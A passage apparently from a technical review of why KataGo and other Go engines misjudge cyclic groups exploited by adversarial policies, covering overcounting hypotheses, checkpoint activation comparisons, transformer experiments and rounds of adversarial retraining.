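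The eye version accounts for that more easily, because the input contains no general count of eyes. However, KataGo also receives planes that mark permanently safe areas, and a group that really had only two liberties and two eyes would normally be marked there. The missing mark on a ring with two liberties is therefore a clue that the ring doesn't have two eyes, and the eye version works only if the network makes little use of this clue.

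Global pooling is a weaker objection, because it mixes all the groups together and so offers no simple way to count the liberties or eyes of one ring. Wu's account requires only that training didn't find a complicated way. By contrast, a sum over a single group would include each stone once, even if the group formed a ring. The group-pooling layer in the lightvector experiments took the maximum instead. That can't inflate a count either, since repeating a number doesn't change the maximum, but it also can't add two separate eyes. The layer helped in large capturing races and in endgames where the loss of a liberty required a defensive move far away. Wu didn't report a test on rings.

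A few constructed positions would distinguish the two versions of the hypothesis from each other and from the crude rule that closed groups are safe. The table gives KataGo's expected judgement of a dead ring under each explanation.

| Ring | It recounts liberties | It recounts eyes | It treats rings as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No eyes, many liberties | too safe | correct | too safe |
| One eye, two or three liberties | correct | too safe | too safe |
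| No eyes, two or three liberties | correct | correct | too safe |

For a ring with no eyes, the inner group should be alive, so that the inside can't count as an eye for the ring. A network that counts such a ring's eyes more than once still gets zero. The third row is especially useful, because an error there would be evidence against both of Wu's versions. A network may combine several of these methods, and then the sizes of the errors would matter more than whether they occur.

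### Measurements that could refute it

A stricter test would check when the overcount appears inside the network. A researcher could train a probe on open groups to read liberties or eyes at every block, then apply it to pairs of positions that differ only in whether the group closes into a ring. If Wu's account is right, the reading on the ring will rise above the true number, but only after information has travelled halfway around the ring. That takes 12 convolutions, or 6 blocks, for a ring of 24 stones, and 24 convolutions, or 12 blocks, for a ring of 48.

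If the probe's reading stayed correct through the whole trunk while the ownership map rated the ring as safe, that would be strong evidence against the version tested. An overcount that began at the same block for every size of ring would also be evidence against the account. If the probe measured liberties, a defender of the hypothesis could reply that it had measured the wrong kind. That defence would be much weaker against results from an accurate probe for eyes.

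Shallow networks allow an easier test that needs no probe. A 6-block network has too few convolutions to carry information halfway around a 48-stone ring, so closing the ring shouldn't make the network judge the group to be much safer. Wang and colleagues found that the adversary that beats the 40-block network did poorly against the early 6-block KataGo network it had first trained against, which fits this prediction. The support is weak, because an early network also chooses different moves and could spoil the trap by accident. Having both networks evaluate the same fixed positions would remove this problem.

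KataGo's successive networks improved unevenly after it began to train on ring positions, according to a post in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One*. After about 21 networks, KataGo had learned many basic ring positions but had only just begun to recognise the right move when the ring had a larger eye space. Progress also varied with the shape and its surroundings. This is some evidence against a single faulty count as the cause of all the errors, because correcting it should have helped with every shape at about the same time. But capturing a group with a larger eye space also takes a longer sequence of moves, which the network would have to learn even with a perfect count.

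In the discussion under Wu's comment, Du said that a group at Redwood had looked at a problem related to liberty counting in Leela Zero and hadn't got very far. Du still thought that a rough explanation of the ring error was probably not hard to find.

The most direct test would stop the totals from travelling all the way around the ring. A researcher could use a probe to find the channels that carry them, then block those channels across a narrow strip of the ring without moving any stones. If Wu is right, KataGo should then judge the ring about as well as it judges an open group. If it still rated the ring as safe, something other than those totals would be producing the error. Blocking the same channels on an open chain would show how much damage the intervention does by itself.

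## What changes inside KataGo when a cycle is broken

Only one published study has looked for the ring error inside KataGo. In the fourth version of their paper, Wang and colleagues added an analysis of the network's activations on pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a closed ring and one with an open ring. Two channels stood out, and both changed after KataGo trained on ring positions.

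### Four pairs of boards

The two positions in each pair differ by only one or two stones, because positions from different games differ in too many ways for a comparison of their activations to mean much. The score, the liberties, the best moves and the fate of every group are almost the same in both. The invented nine-by-nine board from earlier, with and without the white stone at G3, would be a suitable pair.

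| Pair | Change | Effect on the ring | True state of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | two adjacent stones swap colours | closed or broken | dead |
| From a researcher's game against KataGo | one stone changes colour | closed or broken | dead |
| Based on an adversary's game against KataGo | one stone moves by one point | closed or one stone short | alive |
| Control, based on the same adversary's game | a different latest move | broken on both boards | the same on both boards |

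The hand-built pair has few possible moves, so the network has little else to evaluate. In the pair from the researcher's game, the colour change shifts the score by at most one point, which doesn't affect who wins. Many versions of KataGo still evaluate the two boards very differently in both pairs. The liberty planes in the input can't explain this, because they are the same on both boards except at the changed stones.

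For the third pair, Wang and colleagues had to alter the game slightly. KataGo had closed the ring with its latest move. Its input marks the last five moves, so moving that stone would also have changed those marks. They had KataGo play a nearby connecting move instead and changed a stone that was already on the board.

Unlike the first two pairs, the third also has no enemy stone blocking the gap, so the network may treat even the open ring as closed.

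### Nine versions of one network

The second comparison keeps the board the same and changes the network. Wang and colleagues took nine checkpoints of KataGo's 40-block network (versions saved at different points in training). The middle one, number 505, was the strongest KataGo network at the time of their main experiments. The last two, 559 and 580, had also been trained on some ring positions and evaluated some of them more accurately. All nine evaluated the boards without search.

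Successive checkpoints are roughly 250 million training steps apart, so checkpoints before 505 can serve as a control for those after it. Checkpoint 455 is about 1.02 billion steps before 505, and 580 is about the same distance after it. Checkpoints 468 and 559 are each about 0.76 billion steps from 505, also on opposite sides. If ordinary training were the only cause of change, 580 should differ from 505 about as much as 455 does.

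The activations can be compared channel by channel because all nine checkpoints come from the same training run. Each channel is a slightly altered version of the same channel in the previous checkpoint. The channels of two separately trained networks would not correspond in this way.

Wang and colleagues measured the largest difference from checkpoint 505 in each layer. Let A be a number in the activations of 505 and B the number in the same place in another checkpoint. The measure is then

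D = max |B − A| / max |A|

with both maxima taken over every channel and every point in the layer. The division matters because activations grow with depth, so the later layers would otherwise show larger differences automatically.

They also averaged each channel over the board before taking the maximum:

D′ = max |mean(B − A)| / max |mean(A)|

Suppose one channel differs by 10 at a single point, and another differs by 1 at all 361 points. The first gives the larger value of D, but its average difference is only 10/361, or about 0.03, while the second channel's is 1, so D′ picks out the second. A channel that changed by 1 on every stone of a 40-stone ring, and nowhere else, would have an average difference of 0.11. D′ can therefore easily miss a change confined to the ring, which is where Wu's running totals would be.

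### Where the retrained networks diverge

Layer 1 is the initial convolution and layers 2 to 41 are the 40 blocks, so layer 26 is the 25th block. Wang and colleagues compared the nine checkpoints on the closed ring from the researcher's game.

By the first measure, the checkpoints differ little up to about layer 11. Checkpoint 580 then gradually diverges from the others, and the gap becomes pronounced around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. By the second measure, all the checkpoints look similar up to layer 21, after which both 559 and 580 diverge from the rest.

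The amount of training can't explain this, since 455 is as far from 505 as 580 is. Training on rings is the obvious explanation, but any other change to KataGo's training at about the same time would have affected the same two checkpoints.

The curves come from a single board, and the paper doesn't report them for an ordinary position or for the open version of the same ring. If 580 differed from 505 just as much on those boards, the change in the late layers would be general rather than specific to rings. Wang and colleagues also published interactive plots of the differences at every layer, which may be enough to check this.

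They suggest that the misjudgement takes place in the later layers, perhaps especially around layer 21. But the fault could instead lie in an earlier layer, because a network can learn to compensate for a fault without removing it. Suppose the early layers count one eye twice on a ring. Training on rings could teach a later layer to give that count less weight when other features indicate a ring. The activations would then diverge only at the later layer, even though the early count was still wrong.

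On Wu's account, the overcount should start after 6 blocks (layer 7) for a ring of 24 stones and after 12 blocks (layer 13) for a ring of 48. If retraining had repaired the count itself, the checkpoints should begin to differ around those layers. The slow separation after layer 11 could reflect such a repair on a large ring, but the sharp break at layer 21 looks more like a later correction. The curves aren't enough to tell which happened, because a small early difference may be important and still be hard to see next to the largest activation in its layer.

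### Two channels at layer 26

To see which channels were responsible, Wang and colleagues drew each layer as 256 small boards, one per channel, with brighter points where the activations differed more. At layer 25 the differences are fairly small. At layer 26, two or three channels differ over the entire board, most clearly the two labelled M4 and K15. (The labels look like points on a Go board, but they refer to channels in the plot.)

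These channels first stood out in the comparison of checkpoints 505 and 580 on the same closed ring. They stood out again when Wang and colleagues kept the network fixed at 505 and compared the closed ring with the broken one, both in the researcher's game and in the pair built by hand. The differences had the opposite sign in the hand-built pair, which the team traced to whose turn it was.

With the living ring, M4 and K15 still stood out, but more faintly. In the control pair they showed nothing unusual.

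The match between the two kinds of comparison is probably not a coincidence. There are 32,640 ways to choose two channels out of 256, so two pairs chosen at random would almost never be the same. Some channels vary more than others whatever changes on the board, which makes a chance match more likely than that, but the control suggests that M4 and K15 don't react to just any changed stone. The researchers also found the channels on one board and then saw the same pattern on another, so they didn't just pick the most striking picture from a single position.

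The sample is still very small. The four pairs come from three sources, since the control and the living ring are based on the same game. All the checkpoints come from one training run. The results for individual channels are images, with no number for how far M4 or K15 shifted in each pair.

Some channels in early layers also differed over the whole board. Wang and colleagues gave them little weight because the overall differences in those layers were small. That is reasonable when looking for the largest effect, but a search for the origin of the error should include these channels, since later layers could be amplifying a small early signal.

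### A ring detector or an estimate of the winner

M4 and K15 may mostly reflect the network's estimate of who is winning, rather than anything about rings. That estimate changes when a dead ring is broken, because the network stops misjudging a large group. The table compares the results with what the simplest form of each explanation predicts.

| Comparison | Channels detect rings | Channels track the predicted winner | Result |
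|---|---|---|---|
| Dead ring, closed and broken | large difference | large difference | large difference |
| Same dead ring, before and after retraining | little difference | large difference | large difference |
| Living ring, closed and one stone short | large difference | small difference | faint difference |
| Ring already broken on both boards | no difference | no difference | nothing unusual |

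The second row favours the predicted-winner explanation, because the ring is on the board for both networks and only their evaluations should differ. A ring detector would fit that row only if retraining had changed the detector. The third row also seems to favour the predicted-winner explanation, because KataGo is really winning on both boards of that pair, so its estimate should change little.

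Wang and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the faint response, that the group is alive whether or not the loop creates an illusion of safety. But the open board in that pair is only one stone short of a ring, so a detector that also responds to near-rings would give a faint difference too. Comparing a board that has a living ring with one where an enemy stone blocks the gap would distinguish the two explanations.

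Two other details suggest that these channels estimate the winner. KataGo predicts results from the point of view of the player to move, so a channel that tracked the winner would change sign with the turn, as these channels do. The value head averages each channel over the board, so a shift at every point affects it much more than a shift confined to the ring. If M4 and K15 keep their role through the remaining 15 blocks, they could have a large effect on the value head.

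Global pooling could produce such a shift, because it adds the same amount to a channel at every point. Ordinary convolutions could too, because by layer 26 they can carry information across the whole board.

If the shift is about the same everywhere, M4 and K15 can't by themselves represent the judgement that the ring is alive, because they don't indicate which group it applies to. KataGo's ownership map does assign the ring's stones to a player, so other channels must contain information specific to those points.

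A simple test would compare two boards that differ by as few stones as possible. Both would have a large group that doesn't form a ring and whose fate decides the game, but the group would be alive on one board and dead on the other. If M4 and K15 shift as much as they did for the rings, they track the evaluation in general. The test needs no retraining or patching, and the 40-block checkpoints are public.

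### Work since 2023

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a follow-up that traces the cyclic failure inside KataGo. Du named the cyclic attack as a particularly interesting application in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, but the published work has mostly addressed other questions. The project site, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes attempts to defend KataGo and new attacks that beat the defences. These show which networks still lose, but not what happens inside them.

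The closest later work is by Ju and colleagues, who studied their own 10-block networks instead of KataGo. They added an ownership output to two networks and compared its predictions with the true owners in 24 games with rings. This directly tests whether a network misjudges the group, but it measures an output and doesn't locate the cause.

One of Ju and colleagues' networks has attention layers, in which each point gives a weight to every other point and uses these weights to collect information. They drew the weights for a few points in two games, one with a ring and one with a ladder. In one picture, the weights fall only on white stones that survive to the end of the game, even though those stones are spread over the whole board. This hints that the network can distinguish living stones from dead ones. But each picture shows only one part of one attention layer, and the researchers didn't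 change any weights to see whether the network's judgement depended on them.

### Tracing the error

A researcher would first run checkpoint 505 on a closed dead ring and patch channels M4 and K15 at layer 26, replacing their values with those from the broken ring. This would change 722 of the layer's 92,416 numbers. Both boards need the same player to move, since the channels' sign depends on whose turn it is.

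The researcher would then check the predicted ownership of the ring and the estimate of who will win. If both become correct, the misjudgement of the ring passes through these channels. If the estimate of the winner becomes correct but the ownership map still shows the ring as alive, the channels encode an evaluation of the whole game, and the error about the group is stored elsewhere. If neither changes much, the channels are probably a by-product, or other channels carry the same information.

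The reverse patch, from the closed ring to the broken one, would test whether the two channels can create the error on a board that the network judges correctly. Patching the same values into ordinary positions would show whether they make any position look better for one side. Since the checkpoints share their channels, a researcher could also copy M4 and K15 from 580 into 505 on the same board. No stones would change, but 505's later layers might use the copied values differently than 580's do.

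Patching at layer 26 can't show where the error begins. The simplest way to find out is to measure the difference between the closed and broken boards at every layer and every stone of the ring. Wang and colleagues reported such measurements only for the comparison of checkpoints. The two boards differ at one or two points, so convolutions can spread the effect by at most two points per block. A difference that moved steadily along the ring would suggest that the network passes information from stone to stone, while one that appeared everywhere at once would suggest global pooling.

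A probe could then test whether the travelling information is a count. In *Go has been un-solved*, a discussion on LessWrong, Wu describes a separate total for each direction, which a probe for the whole group's liberties might miss. A better test would train one probe for each direction, using open chains where the number of liberties to each side of a stone is well defined, and then apply the probes to the paired boards. If Wu is right, the readings at each stone should match the true counts on the broken board but keep rising on the closed one. Similar probes for eyes would be easier to interpret.

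The last step would be to work backwards from M4 and K15, as Du did from channel 118 in Leela Zero. If a pooling block feeds them, the researcher can check which of its pooled channels differ between the two boards. Before pooling, those channels have a value for each point, which may show whether the signal comes from the ring's stones, the group inside it or somewhere else. The researcher could then use path patching to trace the signal back towards the first layer at which the closed ring looks safer than the broken one.

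The same measurements on checkpoint 580 would show what retraining changed. If the early counts are still inflated and only the later layers have learned to discount them, the network could still misjudge rings of unfamiliar sizes or shapes. Tseng and colleagues found that a later KataGo network, with more training on such positions, still lost to an adversary that built larger, oblong rings. This result is consistent with a partial correction, but it could also mean that the network has learned only some of the moves needed to save a ring.

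## Whether convolution is the cause: tests with transformers

According to Wu, the ring error arises because convolutions have to pass totals from stone to stone. A transformer's attention layers connect any two points in one step, so if convolution is the cause, a transformer engine should misjudge rings less often or not at all.

Two teams have tested whether convolution is the cause, and their results seem to conflict. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional trunk with attention layers, and the engine still lost to the cyclic attack. Ju and colleagues added a few attention layers to a convolutional network, and it lost far less often.

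### How attention could count a ring

For each point p, an attention layer computes

new(p) = Σ w(p, q) × v(q)

where the sum runs over all points q on the board, v(q) is information stored at q, and w(p, q) is the weight that p gives to q. The weights depend on the current numbers at both points, and for each p they add up to one, so the result is an average.

In the earlier ring of 24 stones with four liberties, attention that weights all 24 stones equally produces an average of 4/24 liberties per stone. Each liberty enters the sum once, whether the chain is open or closed, and a network that also has the group's size can recover the count of four.

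The network first has to identify which stones belong to the group, or the average will mix several groups. It could do this by spreading a label along the stones. Unlike a total, a label doesn't grow when it comes back around a ring.

A transformer may not learn this method in training, however. An attention layer can also put all its weight on a neighbouring point and copy the total stored there, and the rest of the layer can then add the stone's own liberties. This is the same faulty method that Wu describes for convolutions. A transformer that judged rings correctly would therefore support his explanation, but one that failed would only show that the error doesn't require convolution.

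### An engine with an attention trunk

Tseng and colleagues used a vision transformer, a design from image recognition that cuts a picture into patches. Each patch covers two by two points, so a 19×19 board, padded to 20×20, becomes 100 patches. The trunk has 16 attention layers and stores 384 numbers for each patch. The engine keeps KataGo's inputs and output layers, so it still receives the hand-coded facts about liberties and ladders.

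The transformer learned from self-play, starting with 4 layers and moving to 8 and then 16. Each larger network first trained on the games of the smaller ones. Training took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 graphics processor, less than 3% of the computation used to train the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked. As a control, Tseng and colleagues trained a 10-block convolutional network with the same self-play settings. It was about as strong as the 8-layer transformer and had a fifth as many parameters, so attention gave no advantage for ordinary play.

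The 16-layer engine plays at a strong professional level, but it's less certain that it is superhuman. Tseng and colleagues estimate its rating at 3863 Elo with 32,768 visits and 3974 with 65,536. The highest rating any person had reached by May 2024 was 3877. The project's page *Vision transformer* also gives 3877 for the engine with 32,768 visits. The engine's ratings all come from games against KataGo networks and rely on the team's further estimate to place them on the human scale, so differences of 14 or 97 points from the human record mean little.

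The engine also won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying a complicated corner opening called the Flying Dagger. KataGo had the same weakness until its training included positions from that opening.

### The attack still works

The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. This is close to its results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two convolutional engines that it also hadn't trained against, so the low win rate isn't evidence that attention helped.

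Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the transformer, raising the transformer's search in steps to 2,048 visits. The resulting adversary won 78% of its games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. The extra training took 409 processor-days, almost three quarters as many as training the transformer had taken.

In one of the published games, the adversary claims the centre at move 17 and finishes its inner group by move 49. The transformer closes a ring around this group at move 248 and captures the group at move 255. The adversary then plays back into the empty space and builds a second inner group, which renews the threat to the ring. By move 283 the ring can no longer be saved, and the adversary captures it at move 335. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits without computer help, and Tseng and colleagues rate this the easiest of his attacks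 on the engines in their study.

The wins alone don't show that the transformer misjudges rings in particular. Better evidence comes from two positions that the team built on an 11×11 board, both winning for Black. In the position with a closed ring, the transformer at 512 visits gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% over ten trials. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the average fell to 1.7%. Wu had found that a closed ring triggers the same error in KataGo. This is only one pair, though, and more search reduced the error, with the estimate for the closed ring falling to 6.5% at 2,048 visits.

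The 11×11 result also bears on whether 16 layers are too few to analyse a whole board. If depth were the problem, the transformer should do much better on small boards, but the trained adversary still beat it regularly on 13×13. KataGo's 40-block network was also vulnerable down to 12×12. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a few more layers wouldn't help, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would.

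The convolutional control network was also highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the weakness that adversary exploits isn't specific to attention. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger, but the convolutional one did so at a lower playing strength. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers may be slightly more robust than convolutional networks of the same strength.

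### Three attention layers among convolutions

Ju and colleagues call their design ResTNet. The version they tested on rings has ten blocks, seven convolutional and three with attention. Three convolutional blocks come first, then an attention block, then two convolutional blocks and an attention block, then two more convolutional blocks and a final attention block. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each point on the board and doesn't group points into patches.

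They chose this pattern after experiments on 9×9 boards, where six-block networks played against KataGo with two seconds per move. The network with two convolutional blocks followed by an attention block, repeated once, won 60.8% of its games, compared with 54.6% for convolutions alone and 39.9% for attention alone. The attention-only network took more than twice as long per position as the convolutional one, so it could also evaluate fewer positions in its two seconds.

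For the 19×19 board, Ju and colleagues trained the hybrid and an ordinary 10-block convolutional network on the same million games between strong human players. They then tested both on 24 games that contain rings, taken from *Cyclic attack*, a page of sample games between the original adversary and KataGo.

The first test compared each network's ownership map late in the game with the true owners. If White owns a stone's point (−1) and the network predicts v, the squared error is (v + 1)². It ranges from 0 when the network is certain and right to 4 when it is certain and wrong, and a network that always predicts 0 has an error of 1. The mean error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. Errors this large must come mainly from the ring's stones, because most of the board is easy to judge so late in a game.

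The hybrid's average is therefore slightly worse than expressing no opinion about any stone. The individual games vary widely.

| Mean squared error in a game | Convolutional network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 3 games | 4 games |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1 game | 9 games |
| 1 to 3.6 | 9 games | 11 games |
| Above 3.6 | 11 games | none |

An error above 3.6 means the network was nearly certain of the wrong owner. If it gave every stone the same value, it assigned the wrong owner a probability of about 95% or more. The hybrid avoided such extreme mistakes, but in many games it still favored the wrong owner or was close to undecided.

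In the second test, each network played 720 games against the original adversary, 30 from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of its games and the hybrid 23.91%. The hybrid lost less often from every position, but the difference varied widely. From one position the convolutional network lost 70% of its games and the hybrid none, while from another they lost 20% and 17%. Ju and colleagues give margins of error of about three percentage points, calculated as if all 720 games were independent. Because the games started from only 24 positions, the uncertainty about rings in general is larger.

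A correct ownership map didn't guarantee a good result. In three of the games, the convolutional network's ownership error was below 0.01, yet it lost between 67% and 93% of the games it played from the openings with the same numbers. This is probably because the ownership test used late positions, while the network had to detect the danger earlier to save the ring.

### The ladder probe

Ju and colleagues also tested whether attention helps with ladders, which depend on distant stones but don't involve loops. They collected about 1.66 million ladders from human games. The fleeing group escaped in half of these ladders. For each of the two networks, they trained a probe to predict 1 if the group escapes and −1 if it doesn't.

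On 166,500 other ladders, the probe's accuracy was 59.15% for the convolutional network and 80.01% for the hybrid. An answer counted as correct only if it was above 0.5 for an escape or below −0.5 for a capture. A probe that gave 0.4 for every escape and −0.4 for every capture would therefore score 0%, despite always having the right sign. The convolutional network's low score could come partly from answers that had the right sign but were too close to zero. Scoring by sign alone would distinguish such answers from missing information.

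The comparison also lacks a baseline from an untrained network. Such a baseline is especially important here because even a random attention layer mixes information from the whole board, which could make ladders easier for the probe to detect. The 21-point gap suggests that attention makes distant information more accessible, but it doesn't show that the hybrid uses this information to choose its moves.

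### What attention maps leave out

An attention map shows how much weight one point gives to each of the others. Besides the map that highlights living stones, Ju and colleagues show one that highlights the unsettled centre of a board and gives low weight to three areas that one player surrounds. Another, from a ladder position, highlights three fleeing black stones and the distant black stone they can reach.

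These pictures are easy to relate to Go, which is part of the appeal of using one set of numbers per point. *Chessformer* (Monroe, 2026) makes a similar case for a chess transformer, whose attention patterns can be traced to individual squares. But a weight shows only where a layer collects information. Suppose a point gives 90% of its weight to a stone whose stored value is 0 and 10% to a stone whose value is 5. The result is 0.5, and all of it comes from the stone that looks unimportant on the map.

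The values stored at each point also reflect stones within at least six points of it, because the hybrid's first attention layer comes after three convolutional blocks. A map that highlights living stones could come from an assessment of life and death, or from something simpler, such as many nearby liberties.

Selection is another problem, because the hybrid produces so many attention maps that some would probably match a Go concept by chance. It has three attention blocks with four sets of weights in each, which gives 12 maps for every point, or 4,332 for a full board. Even a map that matches a concept might not affect the hybrid's judgement. Du found that some of Leela Zero's channels appeared to play out a ladder but had no effect on its judgement. A researcher could test this in the hybrid by redirecting the weights from the living stones to other stones and checking whether the ownership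 map changes.

### Why the results differ

| | Tseng and colleagues | Ju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk | 16 attention layers | 7 convolutional and 3 attention blocks |
| Training games | its own self-play | a million human games |
| Adversary | original, then trained against this engine | original only |
| Start of the test games | empty board | 24 positions with a ring |
| Losses | 2.5% to the original, 78% to the retrained | 23.91% |

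The most important difference is that the adversary was trained further against the transformer, which raised its win rate from 2.5% to 78%, although the 78% came at a much higher visit count. Nobody has reported training an adversary against the hybrid, which would very likely lose more often too if someone did. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid, which comes from the earlier paper *ResTNet* (2024), as more robust but still vulnerable. Ju and colleagues also don't report how much search their networks used in these games, so the loss rates in the table aren't comparable.

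The fall in ownership error is harder to dismiss, since it doesn't depend on the adversary's choice of moves. But the 24 games may favour the hybrid, because the adversary steered them towards rings that suited its attack on KataGo, a convolutional engine. A network with a different architecture may make its worst mistakes on other rings. Newly built pairs of closed and broken rings would be a fairer test.

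The two results are compatible. The transformer shows that an engine can have the ring error without a convolutional trunk, so replacing convolution isn't enough to remove the error. Ju and colleagues' comparison suggests that architecture still affects the size of the error, because both of their networks learned from the same games. The small advantage that Tseng and colleagues saw over their control also suggests this.

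Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely remaining cause. The convolutional network of Ju and colleagues is evidence that self-play isn't the full explanation, since it was trained on human games and still assigned many rings to the wrong player with near certainty. However, large rings are rare in both human games and self-play.

Neither experiment tests whether a network passes totals around the ring. The transformer could have learned to do this. A ring of 24 stones along the edge of a seven-by-seven square crosses 12 of the transformer's patches, so information that moves one patch per layer would get halfway around in six layers, leaving ten layers that could use the inflated count. The transformer may instead have learned a cruder rule, that closed groups are safe. Its failure makes this explanation somewhat more plausible, because an attention network has less need to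 pass totals between neighbours.

Blocking attention between distant patches would help distinguish the two explanations. If the transformer still judged open groups well and overrated rings, it would be relying on local information. The researcher could then check whether the error first appears at a later layer on larger rings, as it should if the network passes totals around them.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a rule of thumb that any architecture could learn. An eye in the middle of the board is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule can fail when a group forms a loop, as in the two-headed dragon. On its own, the rule would make living rings look dead, the opposite of the error the adversary exploits. But it shows how a transformer could also learn a shortcut that is reliable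 for ordinary groups but fails on rings.

### KataGo's own transformers

KataGo's own transformers, officially supported since version 1.17.0 in July 2026, are much stronger engines to test. According to KataGo's site, they are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. As of 15 September, the developers believed training problems were still limiting the transformers and were experimenting with fixes.

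The highest-rated of these transformers has 11 blocks and 768 channels, according to its name. If each block contains one attention layer, it is wider than Tseng and colleagues' engine but not deeper, so testing it wouldn't show whether a much deeper transformer avoids the error.

KataGo's updates on the transformers report no results for cyclic groups. Even a good result would be hard to attribute to attention, because KataGo's training has included ring positions since December 2022. Testing whether attention helps would require comparing a transformer with a convolutional network trained on nearly the same data. The 28-block network that KataGo added in March 2026 is a candidate, since a contributor trained it mostly on the project's public games. Both networks should evaluate the same closed and broken rings without search, including sizes and shapes missing from the training positions.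 Each should then play an adversary trained against it.

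## Whether rare training positions are the cause: tests with retraining

Engines with and without convolutions misjudge rings, but they all learned from games in which large rings almost never occur. Wu has always attributed the errors to this shortage of examples as well as to convolution. Adding ring positions to the training data tests whether the shortage is a cause. KataGo has trained on such positions since December 2022. The retrained networks resist the original attack, but new adversaries have still found rings that beat them.

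### What a wrong judgement costs in training

Wu estimates that fewer than one natural game in a thousand contains a large ring that isn't already safe for other reasons. Wu also points out, in the post that luigi quotes, that many rings live anyway, so the mistake often does no harm.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how little the error adds to the average loss that training minimizes. Suppose one game in 1,000 contains a doomed ring, and for a quarter of that game the network gives the eventual loser a 99% chance of winning. The loss in those positions is 4.6, which adds about 0.0012 to the average over all positions. If the network usually gives the actual winner a 60% chance in ordinary positions, raising that to 60.1% would lower the average by about 0.0017, which is more than eliminating the error on rings would.

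Self-play may also keep these positions rare. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an engine explores too little when its only opponent has the same strength and reasons in the same way. If the network playing both sides also rates a doomed ring as safe, the owner has no reason to avoid forming it and the opponent has no reason to attack it. The ring may then survive to the end of the game, and the network learns from the result that such rings live. The point about rings is an inference, since nobody appears to have counted how often self-play leaves a doomed ring on the board.

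### Starting games from rings

KataGo's self-play games normally begin on an empty board, but a small share begin from positions the engine is known to misjudge. From December 2022, 0.08% of games began from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. Online players then found other kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as KataGo's developers added positions containing them.

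KataGo played both sides of these games, without the adversary, so it had to discover the captures itself. In the thread by RobertJasiek, Wu said that the learning has to spread backwards from the end of the fight. When a ring is a few moves from capture, the search can find the capture, and the network learns to evaluate such positions correctly. A search from a slightly earlier position can then rely on those evaluations, so the network learns to evaluate the earlier position too, and so on. In early 2023 most of the improvement was still in positions close to the capture, and Wu thought an attacker could probably still win by making the capture unavoidable much earlier.

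Posts in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* track this learning from network to network. In one position, the policy head's probability for the right move rose from 2% to 7.8% over three successive networks. In a later test, the search found the key move after about 5,000 visits with one network and about 500 with the next. Most of those visits came before the search first tried the move. It then needed only a few more, because both networks already correctly evaluated the simpler positions that followed.

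The original adversary had won all 1,000 of its games against the June 2022 network without search. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that it won only 118 of 2,000 games, or 5.9%, against a May 2023 network, also without search. The later network has 60 blocks instead of 40 and had more ordinary training, so these results alone don't prove that the ring positions caused the drop. But Tseng and colleagues note that the adversary's win rate fell sharply within several hundred million training steps after the positions were added to KataGo's training, and this timing makes them the likely cause.

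The retrained network improved even though it is still convolutional, so a convolutional trunk can learn to handle at least some large rings.

### New attacks on the retrained networks

The defence worked much less well against adversaries trained to beat the new networks. Wang and colleagues trained the first of these adversaries, and Tseng and colleagues trained the other two.

| KataGo network | Time since ring training began | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
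|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | not reported |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% |

Each row has a different adversary, so the rising win rates don't mean that KataGo got worse. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the attack on the December network to the training data. By May, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary in the last row, which builds larger, oblong rings. They started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 processor-days, compared with 41,511 for the KataGo network it beat.

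Retraining doesn't seem to have created the weakness to oblong rings. The new adversary also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained against that network won 27%. KataGo had probably been misjudging these rings all along, and its training positions hadn't covered them.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve a ring. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but the ko rule forbids it. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's summary, explains that the adversary can then take a key point and bring a dead group back to life. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it works less well against deeper searches.

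KataGo's input marks moves that the ko rule forbids, but the ban begins only after the adversary captures the two stones. To avoid the mistake, the network has to predict the ban from the position and the rules in force. When Wu changed the ko rule in the network's input, its predictions in these positions stayed the same. He explained that in ordinary games, similar shapes are harmless because the moves come in a different order, and the exact version of the rule almost never matters.

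The gift attack therefore supports the idea that rare exceptions cause blind spots, even in positions without a cyclic group. This weakness was also easier to fix than the cyclic one. After KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, the same adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network. However, Tseng and colleagues don't report training another adversary to find variants of the attack.

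### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only the rings that people have thought of. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process, starting from the June 2022 network and the original adversary. Each round had two steps.

1. The victim trained against a frozen copy of the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest. The self-play was there to preserve its ordinary strength.
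2. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of the improved victim until it won most games at a chosen search depth or had used up its computing budget.

The table gives the training in processor-days and the attack the adversary found in each round. The victim trained against that attack in the next round.

| Round | Victim's training | Adversary's training | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | small living group inside a ring that has an eye |
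| 2 | 16 | 439 | very large inner group |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | another ring, with no details given |
| 4–6 | 58 | 2,361 | small inner group at the edge of the adversary's territory, which the victim cuts off |
| 7–8 | 52 | 799 | inner group with one to three ko fights |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | small, diamond-shaped inner group |

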